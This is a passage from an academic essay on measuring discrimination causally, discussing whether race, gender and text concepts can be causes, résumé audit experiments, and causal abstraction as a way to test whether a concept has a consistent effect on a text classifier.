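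Modularity, the requirement that each cause can be set separately, also supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it, because it applies only to variables in the same model. A model shouldn't include both "summer" and "August" as separate causes of ice cream sales, but it can include either one alone. Race and the features that make it up may likewise belong in different models, and researchers working on causal abstraction are trying to specify how two such models relate.

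The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that some systems, such as the flow of gas in a carburetor, are not modular. Pearl's reply to this is more direct: we can suppose a change to one part of a model even if no tool could make that change. This works for obesity, which Pearl's "Lady Nature" could change on its own, but not for constitution. Even Lady Nature could not make it August in the Northern Hemisphere without making it summer, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that better tools wouldn't help in such cases.

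The remaining question is whether race and sex are related to other features in the way that summer is related to August. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann concede that an individual Catholic can lack belief in the Pope's authority, even though that belief may help make Catholicism the religion it is. Their example is Clara, a Catholic who rejects the Pope and hasn't been to Mass since she was six. A researcher could easily describe her to an employer and record the response. The paper's claim is about the category as a whole. If all Catholics started going to a synagogue on Saturdays, "Catholic" would mean something else, and people might treat Catholics differently.

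This is a strong objection to some uses of causal models. A researcher who predicts how admissions would work in a society where men and women choose math equally often can't assume that admissions officers there would react to sex as they do today. The objection is much weaker against changing "she" to "he" in one application. That edit doesn't change what people expect of women, so the officer brings the same expectations to both versions.

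Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also don't give a method for deciding which features make up a category. They explicitly leave this question aside, even for the Pope and Catholicism. The choice of a department could be part of what it means socially to be a woman and still have ordinary causes in one woman's life. For example, her teachers may have steered her away from math years before she applied. That link can be causal in a model of her life even if it is constitutive in a description of the category.

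### Correlation, causation and constitution in a text

It matters a great deal for a classifier which of these relations holds between a concept and the other features of a text. The restaurant reviews include examples of all three.

| Relation | Example | Can the feature stay fixed when the concept changes? | Result of holding it fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Reviews that praise the food also tend to praise the service, because both are better in good restaurants | Yes | Removes confounding |
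| Causation | A bad meal makes the diner write a longer review | Yes | Leaves out the effect that passes through length |
| Constitution | Overall sentiment consists of the judgments about food and service | Not if all the parts stay fixed | Leaves no change to measure |

Reviews that praise the food and criticize the service may be rare, but a tester can write as many as she needs. She can also write a short review of a terrible meal, but she must then state that she measured only the part of the effect that doesn't depend on length. She can't write a comparable review for the last row.

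A small formula shows what goes wrong. Let F be the sentiment about food and W the sentiment about service, each equal to 1 if positive, −1 if negative and 0 if the review doesn't mention it. Define overall sentiment as their sum, O = F + W, and suppose a model gives each review the rating

3 + F + W

We could also write this as 3 + O, or as 3 + ½F + ½W + ½O. All three formulas give the same rating for every possible review. But if we read the number in front of O as the effect of overall sentiment with food and service held fixed, that effect is 0 in the first formula, 1 in the second and ½ in the third. We can't find out which is correct by collecting more data, because O never changes while F and W stay the same.

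The tester can still change overall sentiment by changing one of its parts. Suppose a second model gives the rating 3 + 1.5F + 0.5W. Raising O from 0 to 1 by adding praise for the food raises the rating by 1.5, whereas adding praise for the service raises it by 0.5. This is again the problem of a treatment with several versions, and she can handle it by reporting the two effects separately.

Whether a relation is constitutive also depends on how the tester defines the concept. Some reviews end with a verdict such as "all in all, a wonderful evening". If "overall sentiment" means the verdict in that sentence, a tester can reverse it without changing the comments on the lobster and the waiter, though the resulting review may be odd.

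### Gender and what people expect of it

Gender in a biography raises the same difficulty as the marriage to Bill. Whether a person conforms to expectations depends on both their gender and what they do, so changing an assertive man into a woman changes either the assertiveness or the conformity. Dembroff and colleagues discuss Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins, a Supreme Court case in which a firm denied a woman promotion partly because she cursed and didn't wear makeup. They note that the firm objected to cursing and a bare face only in a woman, not in general.

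An invented classifier that scores biographies for the label "manager" could behave similarly:

| | Described as assertive | Described as gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Woman | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Changing "he" to "she" lowers the score of an assertive person by 0.2 and raises the score of a gentle person by 0.2. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the average effect of gender is zero. The effect is also zero for every biography if the tester holds conformity fixed, as the government's lawyers did. Yet the four scores show that the classifier rewards people for matching a stereotype, and we can see this without first deciding which comparison gives the true meaning of "had he been a woman".

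Even four scores can miss a case like the employer who despises effeminate qualities. If a screening model lowers the score of every applicant described as caring, swapping the applicants' gender will not reveal this. The tester would have to treat "caring" as a separate concept and edit it. She could then measure how much the word lowers an applicant's score, but not whether the model learned to penalize it because of its association with women. To find that out, she would have to study the model's training data.

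### Topic, vocabulary and overlap

Topic is the clearest example of constitution in a text, because an article's vocabulary largely makes up its topic. A football report shares words like "the" and "said" with an article about monetary policy, but if an editor kept all its words, the report would still be about football.

This makes it impossible to estimate the effect of topic from existing articles while controlling for the whole text. Such estimates require overlap, also called positivity, which means that every topic must be possible for each text the researcher holds fixed. But a complete text determines its topic. New families could restore overlap by moving into the segregated district in Tolbert's example, but no new article could restore it here, because it would need the same words as an existing article and a different topic.

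Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study a version of this problem in which a researcher wants to know how an attribute of a text affects a later outcome. For example, she may want to know whether polite emails get faster replies. Complaints may be less polite than other emails and also get slower replies, so she has to control for such differences. She may not know which differences matter, so controlling for the entire text seems safest, but the text includes the words that make an email polite, so overlap fails.

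Their solution is to train a model to summarize each text, then estimate the effect while controlling for the summary instead of the text. The summary has to keep enough information to account for confounding but discard enough to avoid the overlap problem. In the email example, recording only whether the email was a complaint could be enough, because people write both polite and rude complaints. Also recording every "please" and "thank you" would bring back the overlap problem.

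The word "apparent" in their title fits the emails, because being a complaint correlates with rudeness without being part of it, and a summary can keep one and discard the other. It would not fit the case of a researcher who wanted the effect of topic apart from vocabulary. If her summary kept the vocabulary, it would determine the topic almost completely. If it discarded the vocabulary, her estimate would include the vocabulary's effect. That combined effect is sensible to measure, but no collection of texts could provide the separate effect she wanted.

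A tester who edits articles faces the same limit, but she can still hold much else fixed when she changes the topic, including length, tone and reading level. She also has to decide whether some features belong to the topic or to the style. Numbers are one example, since football reports contain scores and articles about monetary policy contain percentages. If a model that predicts whether readers will trust an article responds strongly to numbers, her decision could considerably change the measured effect of topic.

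## Replacing race or gender with its perception, its components or its signals

Employers can respond only to what they learn about an applicant, so researchers who test for discrimination usually change that information rather than the applicant's race. The three main proposals are that such a test measures the effect of the employer's perception of race, of one component of race, or of race itself through a signal. Each proposal should be able to account for the best-known experiment of this kind.

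### The résumé experiment

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They altered the résumés of actual job seekers, sorted them into higher and lower quality, and usually sent an employer two of each. They randomly gave one résumé of each quality a name distinctive of Black Americans, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a name distinctive of White Americans, such as Emily Walsh.

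To find such names, they compared how often Black and White parents gave each first name to babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. They then asked people in public places in Chicago which race they associated with each name, collecting 30 answers per name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are much more common among Black Americans but which many respondents did not recognize as Black names. They were less strict with White names, keeping Neil and Brendan even though only about two-thirds of respondents picked "White" for them.

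Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The first rate is 50% higher, and an applicant would need about eight more years of experience to gain the same 3.2 percentage points. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-sounding ones.

Because the names were randomly assigned to the résumés, they must have caused the gap. It is less clear what about the names mattered. Bertrand and Mullainathan note that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how Black or White a name sounds.

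### The employer's perception

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceived traits instead of actual ones. The treatment is the decider's perception of a person's race, and it happens at the moment the decider first perceives it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write out the resulting effect for a prosecutor who reads case files and decides whether to file charges. If Y is 1 when the prosecutor files charges and 0 otherwise, and x stands for everything in the case apart from race, the average effect is

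E[Y(perceived as Black, x) − Y(perceived as White, x)]

The arrested person's actual race does not appear in the formula.

Defining the treatment as an employer's perception of race, rather than as being Black from birth, helps with post-treatment bias, which arises when a researcher controls for something the treatment affected. An applicant's education and work experience come after birth but before the employer's perception, so the researcher can safely hold them fixed.

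In the 2007 blog post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner warns that this works only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened earlier. The law usually doesn't hold an employer responsible for discrimination that kept an applicant from a better education. But we might not accept a university's argument that it spends less on women's sports because its female students are less interested, since earlier stereotyping probably shaped their interests.

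This definition fits the résumé experiment well, and Bertrand and Mullainathan say that they manipulated the perception of race. However, an experimenter controls only the name, which some employers may not have noticed or connected with a race. If only 80% made the connection, and the rest treated all the names alike, the effect of perceiving race would be 3.2 / 0.8 = 4.0 percentage points. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, therefore recommends measuring the racial "first stage", meaning the contrast in social identity between the individuals being compared.

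Employers may also perceive race before reading anything else. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some employers stopped reading when they saw a Black-sounding name, which would explain why better qualifications helped those applicants so little. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* describes the same problem in email experiments, where the recipient sees the sender's name first and learns the rest only by opening the message. If the treatment is the perception of race, its effects include not reading the rest of the application or email.

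Weinberger objects that the proposal depends on unnecessary details, since we can tell that employers treated the names differently without knowing how many people at each company read the résumé or when they noticed the name. Perception also can't replace race throughout a causal model. An applicant's race may have affected her qualifications through earlier discrimination, but the current employer's perception of her race did not. This second point limits the proposal without refuting it, because Greiner and Rubin designed their treatment to judge one decider's conduct and deliberately left out how applicants got their qualifications.

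Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a more fundamental objection, which resembles Hu's point about referrals. Suppose an employer who thinks an applicant is Black also assumes she is poor. A researcher has to decide whether that assumption is part of perceiving her race or a separate factor to hold fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann observe that some researchers seem to regard a feature as part of what people perceive but control for it anyway, apparently because they believe people who are alike in that respect deserve equal treatment.

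### One component at a time

*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) divides race into elements. Wasow (2015) quotes a list that includes skin color, neighborhood, language and socioeconomic status (*Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*). Nobody can manipulate the whole bundle, but Sen and Wasow think researchers can study its elements by exposing people to a racial cue and measuring the response, or by comparing members of the same group who differ in one changeable element.

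The résumé experiment is an example of exposure to a cue. Bertrand and Mullainathan also varied a second element by assigning the applicants' addresses at random. Applicants from wealthier, more educated or Whiter neighborhoods received more callbacks, and this benefit was no larger for those with Black-sounding names. If race is a bundle of elements, the experiment measured the effects of two of them, and neither effect has to be interpreted as "the effect of race".

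Weinberger objects that this account does not explain which elements belong in the bundle or how they relate to the whole. If a name is just a part of race that an experimenter can change, it is unclear why the experiment contrasted Emily with Lakisha and not with Anne. Both contrasts change the name, but only the first changes what the employer learns about the applicant's race. Weinberger would therefore call the name a proxy for race, distinct from race itself.

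Wasow and Sen (2025) give a partial answer in their lecture slides, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*. They recommend choosing elements that are changeable, help constitute race and are closely correlated with it. For example, about 90% of people with the surname Washington are Black, and 98% of people called Yoder are White. The correlation condition rules out the contrast between Emily and Anne, but only because of what the names convey, which was Weinberger's point.

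The bundle view is more convincing for elements like skin color. The slides cite research in which skin tone explained more economic variation than racial category in Haiti, where most people identify as Black, so a researcher who recorded only race would miss much of the inequality there. In the same research, racial category played a larger role in Guatemala.

### A signal set to the value it would have had

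Weinberger's own proposal uses three variables: C for the category, S for the signal and Y for the outcome. The signal has to track the category reliably, so that outside the experiment S is s when C is c, and s′ when C is c′. The experimenter then compares

E[Y(S = s′)] − E[Y(S = s)]

This looks like an ordinary effect of the signal S. We can learn about the category C from it because the experimenter chooses s′ to be the value the signal would have had if the category had been different. The applicant's race never changes. The experimenter picks the name, so within the experiment it no longer depends on race. But names do depend on race everywhere else, so employers interpret this one as they would any other.

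If C affects Y only through the signal S, the comparison gives the total effect of C. If C also affects Y in another way, such as through qualifications, the comparison gives only the part of the effect that passes through S. Different signals can be used to measure the same effect if they account for everything that reaches the employer by that route, so the number of people who read the résumé doesn't matter.

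Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how its price changes, but a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. Authenticity is valuable only because people value it, but the painting is still an original whatever the listing says. In the same way, race can be a social construct without being identical to the names and features by which people recognize it. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) discusses a Dr. Seuss story in which a creature's race consists of having or lacking a star on its belly, so a machine that adds a star changes the creature's race. Human race is different, because changing the name on a résumé changes only what the reader believes about the applicant's race.

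The proposal also covers studies in which nobody edits a signal. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared racial disparities in police traffic stops by day and by night. They assumed that officers can't see a driver's race in the dark, so a larger disparity in daylight would be evidence that officers take race into account.

If discrimination because of race requires an accurate perception, then a White applicant rejected by an employer who mistook him for Black has not suffered racial discrimination. Weinberger accepts this consequence, though others may dispute it. Under Greiner and Rubin's proposal, the applicant received the same treatment as a Black applicant.

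The main difficulty is deciding which signals to change. In 2017, a group of academics staged the first Clinton–Trump debate of 2016 with the genders reversed and the actors copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male "Clinton" than they had to the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Perhaps viewers had not held Clinton's gender against her, or perhaps people interpret a smile differently on a man, in which case the actor should have smiled less. But then almost every gesture might need adjusting, and asking how viewers would have treated Clinton as a man would become nearly the same as asking how they treat male politicians in general.

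Weinberger concedes that a causal claim has no clear meaning in such a case, but replies that cases differ in degree. A résumé can isolate one signal, as long as the applicant's college or neighborhood doesn't also reveal her race. Qualifications may carry some information about race too. Weinberger acknowledges that holding them fixed depends on the moral assumption that an employer who considers them is not thereby discriminating.

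### What else a name reveals

Employers may infer more than race from a name, so Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether social class explained the gap in callbacks. On average, 61% of babies with the Black women's names in their experiment had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 92% for the White women's names. But if class explained the gap, then among names of the same race and sex, those given by less educated mothers should have received fewer callbacks. In all four groups these names tended to receive more callbacks, though the correlation was never statistically significant.

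That is weak evidence, because there were only about nine names in each group and employers may not know how educated the mothers were. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked people directly. In five surveys, 11,530 respondents judged 1,000 combinations of first and last names. They tended to assume that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with White names. One survey also told respondents what degree the person had. Black names still suggested a lower class, although the gap was much smaller for graduates of an Ivy League university. (Crabtree and colleagues caution that nobody asks a hiring manager to think about the class of a name.)

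Researchers can use Black names from better-educated families to remove the signal of class, but this may also weaken the signal of race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, compares the names DaQuan and Jabari. In New York birth records, about 92% of the children with each name have Black mothers, but only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. Gaddis also found that people are less likely to perceive a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers commonly choose it.

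Age is another complication. *What Age Is in a Name?* (Johfre 2020) tested 228 names and found that most strongly signal age, and that people are much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as White than as Black.

On Greiner and Rubin's proposal, one name therefore produces several perceptions, and the 3.2 points are the effect of perceiving race only if the other assumptions are part of that perception. Crabtree and colleagues leave open whether they are. Associating Black people with a lower class may be one of the ways racial discrimination works, in which case controlling for class would remove part of what researchers want to measure. If class is instead a separate influence, researchers need names that signal different races but the same class.

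The bundle account fits the finding most easily, since a name can change several elements at once, but the experiment doesn't measure the effect of any one of them.

Signal manipulation requires the name that the applicant would have had if her race had been different, and it is unclear whether that name should come from a family of the same class. Weinberger admits that the proposal can't separate race from class, because choosing a signal presupposes some way of distinguishing them. Another problem is that the published gap of 3.2 points measures how employers respond to a clear signal of race, which most Black applicants' first names don't provide. In the New York records, only 18.9% of Black children had a first name more common among Black mothers than White ones. Suppose the same share of Black applicants had names like Lakisha, while the others had names that didn't signal race and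 didn't reduce their callbacks. The average effect of race through first names would then be 0.189 × 3.2, or about 0.6 points.

### From employers to classifiers

Each proposal suggests a different test of a classifier that assigns occupations to biographies.

| Proposal | What the tester varies | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The gender that the model infers | Does the output depend on the inferred gender, whichever words led to it? |
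| Components | Each gendered cue separately | Which words change the output? |
| Signals | The cues that would differ if the subject were a man | Would a man with the same career get a different output? |

The perception test is the hardest to carry out. A tester could ask a language model to state the subject's gender, but a correct answer wouldn't show that the model uses gender when it chooses an occupation. The tester could instead try to alter the model's internal representation of gender, but that is a different kind of experiment from editing a text. The model may also not infer gender at all. For example, a simple classifier that adds up one weight per word can lower the "professor" score for "she" without combining "she", "Nancy" and "mother" into a single estimate of gender. It also has no moment of first perception, because word order doesn't affect the sum.

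Greiner's question about responsibility still applies. A tester who keeps the subject's career the same doesn't count inequalities in the job market against the classifier. That seems reasonable if the classifier only labels occupations, but it is less reasonable if the classifier awards places on a training course meant to reduce those inequalities.

Testing components is easy because the tester can vary the name, the pronouns and the memberships independently, including in combinations that rarely occur, such as "he" with a women's society. But she can miss an effect if she changes only one cue at a time. For example, if a classifier lowers the "professor" score by 0.10 when at least two of these three cues indicate a woman, changing any single cue in a man's biography has no effect, but changing all three lowers the score. She would need to try all eight combinations to see the pattern.

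Someone who suspects bias usually wants the signal test, which changes the name, the pronouns and words like "husband" together and leaves the degrees and jobs unchanged. Language models learn from what people write, so they may well have picked up the same associations with names that the surveys found. A replacement for "Nancy" should therefore suggest a similar age, race and class, or the tester should try many names and report how much the scores vary.

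She also has to decide when to stop editing. Even after De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and pronouns, their classifiers could often predict the subject's gender, so other signals remain in the text. If one of them is a medical specialty that mostly women choose and she leaves it in, she is assuming that the classifier may legitimately use it. Such cases are rare in a short professional biography, but a personal essay about growing up as a girl contains so many that it resembles the debate more than the résumé.

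Signal manipulation works for gender because Nancy Lee has a gender whatever her biography says, and a biography that called her "he" would be wrong. But the words of a review make it positive or negative; they don't signal a separate fact, as a name signals a person's race. If a paid reviewer who has never visited the restaurant writes "excellent lobster", the review is positive about the food, and no fact about the reviewer could make it negative.

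A tester could instead study the diner's private opinion, which does exist outside the text. She would replace the review with the one the same diner would have written after a worse meal. But a polite diner might praise the food anyway, so the edit would change almost nothing. The result would be correct for the diner's opinion but would not show how the model responds to negative reviews.

The lack of an outside fact also makes the edits harder to check. A tester choosing a man's name can consult birth records, but no record lists the words a negative review would have contained. She can only ask readers whether the edited text is negative, and many different texts would pass that test.

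## Concepts as coarse descriptions of an input

Many different wordings can make a review negative, just as many different shades count as red. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a coarse description, such as "red" or "negative", can replace a detailed one in a causal model without making the model wrong. Philosophers have used it to answer the argument that race and gender can't be causes because nobody can separate them from the features that make them up. It also leads to a test of whether a concept has a single effect on a classifier.

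### A bird that pecks at red things

The usual example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Someone trains a bird to peck at red objects of any shade, and it pecks at a crimson one. We could say that the bird pecked because the object was crimson, or because it was red. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, explain that "crimson" is misleading because it suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet object, when it would have pecked at that too.

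Each answer has its own causal model. The shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise) causes the pecking in the detailed model, while the color (red or blue) causes it in the coarse one. An alignment, written τ, maps values in the detailed model to values in the coarse model. Here it maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

A good alignment must also be causally consistent, which means that changing and then summarizing gives the same result as summarizing and then changing. (This differs from the consistency assumption about potential outcomes.) Suppose we repaint the crimson object cyan. We can watch the bird and summarize what it does, which is to stop pecking. Or we can first summarize the change as red to blue and apply it in the coarse model, which also implies that the bird stops pecking. For this bird, the two procedures agree whatever shades we choose.

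No model with only the values "red" and "blue" can correctly describe the behavior of a bird that pecks only at crimson. Repainting a crimson object scarlet would stop the bird from pecking, but the object's value in the model would still be "red". A model with the values "crimson" and "not crimson" can describe the bird's behavior correctly.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman, Eberhardt and Icard write the condition as

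τ(P_low^I) = P_high^τ(I)

for every intervention I in the detailed model. On the left, P_low^I stands for the probabilities that result from carrying out I in the detailed model, and τ then summarizes them. On the right, τ first turns I into a coarse intervention, and P_high^τ(I) stands for the probabilities that result from carrying that out in the coarse model.

Few coarse descriptions meet this condition exactly, so there is also an approximate form:

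D(τ(P_low^I), P_high^τ(I)) < ε

Here D measures the distance between the two results, and ε is the largest error we accept. The condition must hold for every intervention, so a single intervention with a larger error violates it. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) also defines a version that weights each intervention by its probability, since coarse descriptions are often meant to leave out rare cases. The ideal gas law, for example, leaves out gases that are not in equilibrium.

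An arithmetic example from Geiger and colleagues shows how far the two versions can differ. Suppose a coarse model of addition rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 27 + 38, it computes 20 + 30 = 50, but the true sum, 65, rounds down to 60. The model is off by 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more and is otherwise correct. If all last digits are equally likely, this happens 45% of the time, so the average error is 4.5 and the worst error is 10.

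A convenient choice of probabilities can also make a poor model look exact. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) therefore proposes stricter definitions, the first of which prevents such a choice from hiding a difference between the two models.

### Gender and its parts in separate models

Mossé and his co-authors accept Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's point that a causal model can't contain both gender and the features that make it up, but reply that this is a problem only if a single model has to contain everything relevant. They put gender in one model and those features in another, and do the same for race and other protected attributes.

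The detailed model contains features such as a person's name, pronouns, clothes and education. The coarse model contains gender and possibly its causes and effects, but none of the features that constitute it. The alignment specifies which combinations of features amount to which gender. For example, if someone who had identified as a man changed his name from Andrew to Anne, adopted the pronouns "she" and "her", began wearing skirts and makeup, and enrolled at a women's university, this would plausibly amount to a change of gender. No single change has to be necessary or sufficient.

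In this framework, changing someone's gender still requires changing some of the features that make it up. This is no more of a problem than having to change a red object's shade to turn it blue, because modularity only has to hold within each model. The framework also doesn't require any particular theory of gender. Someone who thinks gender is purely biological can use an alignment that ignores names and clothes.

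This proposal is closest to Sen and Wasow's "bundle of sticks", because an alignment specifies exactly which sticks are in the bundle. Mossé and colleagues are less satisfied with the other two replacements for race and gender, which are perceptions and signals of them. If gender consists partly of names and education, then perceiving someone's gender probably involves perceiving those features, so perceived gender is no easier to isolate than gender itself. Weinberger treats a name as a signal of gender, not a part of it. Mossé and colleagues object that he would have to treat every other feature an experimenter changes or holds fixed, such as the applicant's university and field of work, as a signal too, which might leave nothing for gender to consist of. This objection is weaker for a résumé, because a résumé leaves out most of a person's life.

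### What a résumé study would have to assume

Mossé and colleagues use two alignments to describe a study in which two résumés, R1 and R2, differ only in the applicant's name. The first alignment discards everything about the applicant that isn't on the résumé. The second maps the applicant's features to a gender. Many possible people could have sent each résumé, so let G1 be the most common gender among the people who could have sent R1, and G2 the most common among those who could have sent R2. The study measures the effect of gender if

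P(callback | do(G1)) − P(callback | do(G2)) = P(callback | do(R1)) − P(callback | do(R2))

The experimenter observes the right-hand side. Two assumptions connect it to the left-hand side. The first is that the résumé contains everything about the applicant that affects the employer's decision, which is reasonable because the employer has seen nothing else. The second is that the alignment for gender is causally consistent, so every way of changing the applicant's gender would have the same effect on callbacks.

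The second assumption is much harder to defend. Replacing "Anne" with "Andrew" changes the applicant's most likely gender, but so does replacing Barnard, a women's college, with Columbia, and the two changes may affect employers differently. Mossé and colleagues leave open whether changing only the name gives a causally consistent result. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, call it an open empirical question whether anyone can define race, gender or age coarsely while preserving the effects of the underlying features.

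This assumption is demanding. The 3.2-percentage-point gap in callback rates that Bertrand and Mullainathan found would be the effect of race, in this sense, only if every other change to a résumé that altered the applicant's race would also have lowered the callback rate by 3.2 points. That is hard to believe, since even two names that suggest the same race can suggest different ages and social classes.

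If the effects differ, the researcher has to decide how to combine them. Mossé and colleagues point out that taking an average assumes the average experience is what matters. They cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who argued that to understand discrimination against women, the law should consider the experiences of especially marginalized women, in particular Black women. A researcher who agrees with Crenshaw might report the largest effect instead of the average.

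### Who chooses the alignment

One objection to résumé studies is that they compare unusual groups of people. If the résumé belongs to an engineer, changing "Andrew" to "Anne" replaces a large group of fairly typical men with a small group of less typical women. Mossé and colleagues answer that a comparison can matter even if the groups aren't typical. Someone who thinks that female engineers should have the same opportunities as male engineers has good reason to compare these two groups.

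That reason is moral, and moral views can also affect the alignment itself. In the Supreme Court case about the employee who married Bill, the two sides in effect disagreed about which values gender can take. If the only values are "man" and "woman", whom a person marries is separate from gender. Mossé and colleagues describe an alternative with four values, in which men and women can each be gender-conforming or gender-nonconforming. A man who marries a man then counts as a nonconforming man, so firing him for the marriage is an effect of gender.

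They suggest that causal consistency may help decide between these alignments. If employers treat conforming and nonconforming men very differently, an alignment that combines them will not be very consistent. This is a reason to distinguish the two groups, but it can't show that the distinction is part of gender. Consider Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's example of the admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. Dividing men by earlobe type would also make the model more consistent, but nobody would conclude that earlobes are part of gender. We still need a theory of what gender is to rule out such alignments.

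Using two models does remove one source of confusion. An experimenter might send male and female actors to job interviews, all wearing skirts. In a single causal model, holding clothing fixed while changing gender implies that clothing isn't part of gender. But she may have chosen skirts because people expect men and women to dress differently. With an alignment, she can count clothing as part of gender and still hold it fixed, to compare women who meet those expectations with men who don't.

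Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an alignment, deciding how much inconsistency to tolerate and selecting which groups to compare are partly normative decisions. They reply that this is no objection to causal models as such, because researchers can write these decisions down and others can challenge them. This reply works against the claim that causal models can't represent discrimination at all. But in making it, they concede much of what Hu says about the role of moral judgment, since people with different views of gender may calculate different effects from the same experiment.

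Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, shows that such a choice can change the conclusion of an actual study. He considers effects of the form

y(1, v) − y(0, v′)

where y is a person's response, 1 and 0 are two racial categories, and v and v′ describe the other traits that accompany them. An all-else-equal effect gives both categories the same distribution of other traits. What Leavitt calls a within-race effect gives each category the traits that usually go with it. For example, a researcher might compare how a prosecutor would respond to the case file of a Black person arrested in a poor, largely Black neighborhood with how the same prosecutor would respond to the file of a White person arrested in a rich, largely White one.

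Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. He found no clear preference when he estimated the all-else-equal effect, but a positive one when he estimated the within-race effect. Both estimates use the same randomized data, and he thinks choosing between them means making a claim about what a racial category is. Unlike Mossé and colleagues, he can keep race and the other traits in one model, because he takes membership in a race to depend on actual or presumed descent. On this view, a file that describes a White person with traits more typical of Black people is unusual but possible.

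### When a concept has one effect on a classifier

A text's exact words correspond to the bird's shades, and a concept such as food sentiment corresponds to color. Let τ(x) be the value of the concept in text x, and let f(x) be the classifier's score. If the texts x and x′ are the same apart from how they express the concept, causal consistency requires that

if τ(x) = τ(x′), then f(x) = f(x′)

The restriction to texts that are otherwise the same matters because a review that praises the food may still complain about the service, so we wouldn't expect all reviews that praise the food to get the same score. The effect of food sentiment can also differ from one review to the next. Consistency only requires that, within one review, the score doesn't depend on which words express the praise or complaint about the food. This is the treatment-variation irrelevance assumption, with different wordings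 as the versions of the treatment.

If the condition holds for a particular review, a given change in its food sentiment has the same effect on f whatever wording is used. Of the two invented classifiers compared earlier, B met the condition for gender in the one biography and three edits considered, and A did not.

Testing this is much easier for a classifier than for a job market. Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers can measure and change the smallest parts of a neural network exactly, which they can't do with the weather, a brain or an economy. A test of the input alone doesn't require access to the network's internals. The tester writes several versions of a text with the same concept value, runs f on each and compares the scores. If two versions get clearly different scores, the condition fails. Similar scores are weaker evidence that it holds, because she can't try every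 wording.

This test treats the concept as a summary of the text. Geiger and colleagues also apply causal abstraction to concepts that exist before the text, such as food quality in Abraham and colleagues' restaurant reviews. Their detailed model runs from food quality through the review's words and the network's layers to the predicted rating. They drop every variable except food quality and the rating, which leaves a coarse model in which food quality causes the rating. Dropping the intermediate steps doesn't change the total effect, as Bjøru and colleagues also point out for their own models. The diner's choice of words is part of the process that connects food quality to the rating, so the researcher doesn't have to treat different wordings as equivalent. But the result then depends on how diners write as well as on the classifier.

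### Four ways to describe the lobster

A hypothetical classifier scores how positive a review is, from 0 to 1. A tester takes a review containing the sentence "The lobster was ___" and fills the blank with four phrases. The review scores 0.95 with "great", 0.40 with "not bad", 0.05 with "terrible" and 0.08 with "not good".

Suppose the alignment maps "great" and "not bad" to positive, and "terrible" and "not good" to negative. There are four ways to change the sentiment from positive to negative, and each lowers the score by a different amount:

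| | Change to "terrible" | Change to "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| From "great" | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| From "not bad" | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Causal consistency fails badly here, since the drop ranges from 0.32 to 0.90. The average drop is 0.61, but none of the four drops is within 0.25 of it. Although we can't give one number for the size of the effect, we can still say that negative sentiment lowers the score, because all four differences have the same sign.

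The inconsistency comes almost entirely from "not bad". If the tester separates plain praise from faint praise and compares only "great" with the two negative phrases, the drop is 0.87 or 0.90. The condition then nearly holds, and "about 0.9" fairly describes the effect of replacing plain praise with criticism in this review.

We can express the improvement in terms of ε, using the difference in scores as the distance. A coarse model must predict one score for all positive phrases. The prediction that minimizes the largest error is 0.675, halfway between 0.95 and 0.40, and it is wrong by 0.275 for both phrases. Once faint praise is a separate value, the largest error is 0.015, which comes from giving both negative phrases a score of 0.065.

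Weighting by frequency would make the original alignment look much better. Suppose 95% of positive reviews say "great" and 5% say "not bad", and the coarse model predicts 0.92 for both. Its average error on positive reviews is then only about 0.05, although it is wrong by 0.52 for "not bad". That may be acceptable for estimating the average rating of a thousand reviews, but not for explaining the score of a diner who wrote "not bad".

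A coarser output can also restore consistency. If the classifier outputs only a label, which is positive for any score above 0.3, then "great" and "not bad" are both labeled positive and the two negative phrases aren't. The two-value alignment then works for all four phrases. With a cutoff of 0.5 it fails again, because "not bad" is no longer labeled positive.

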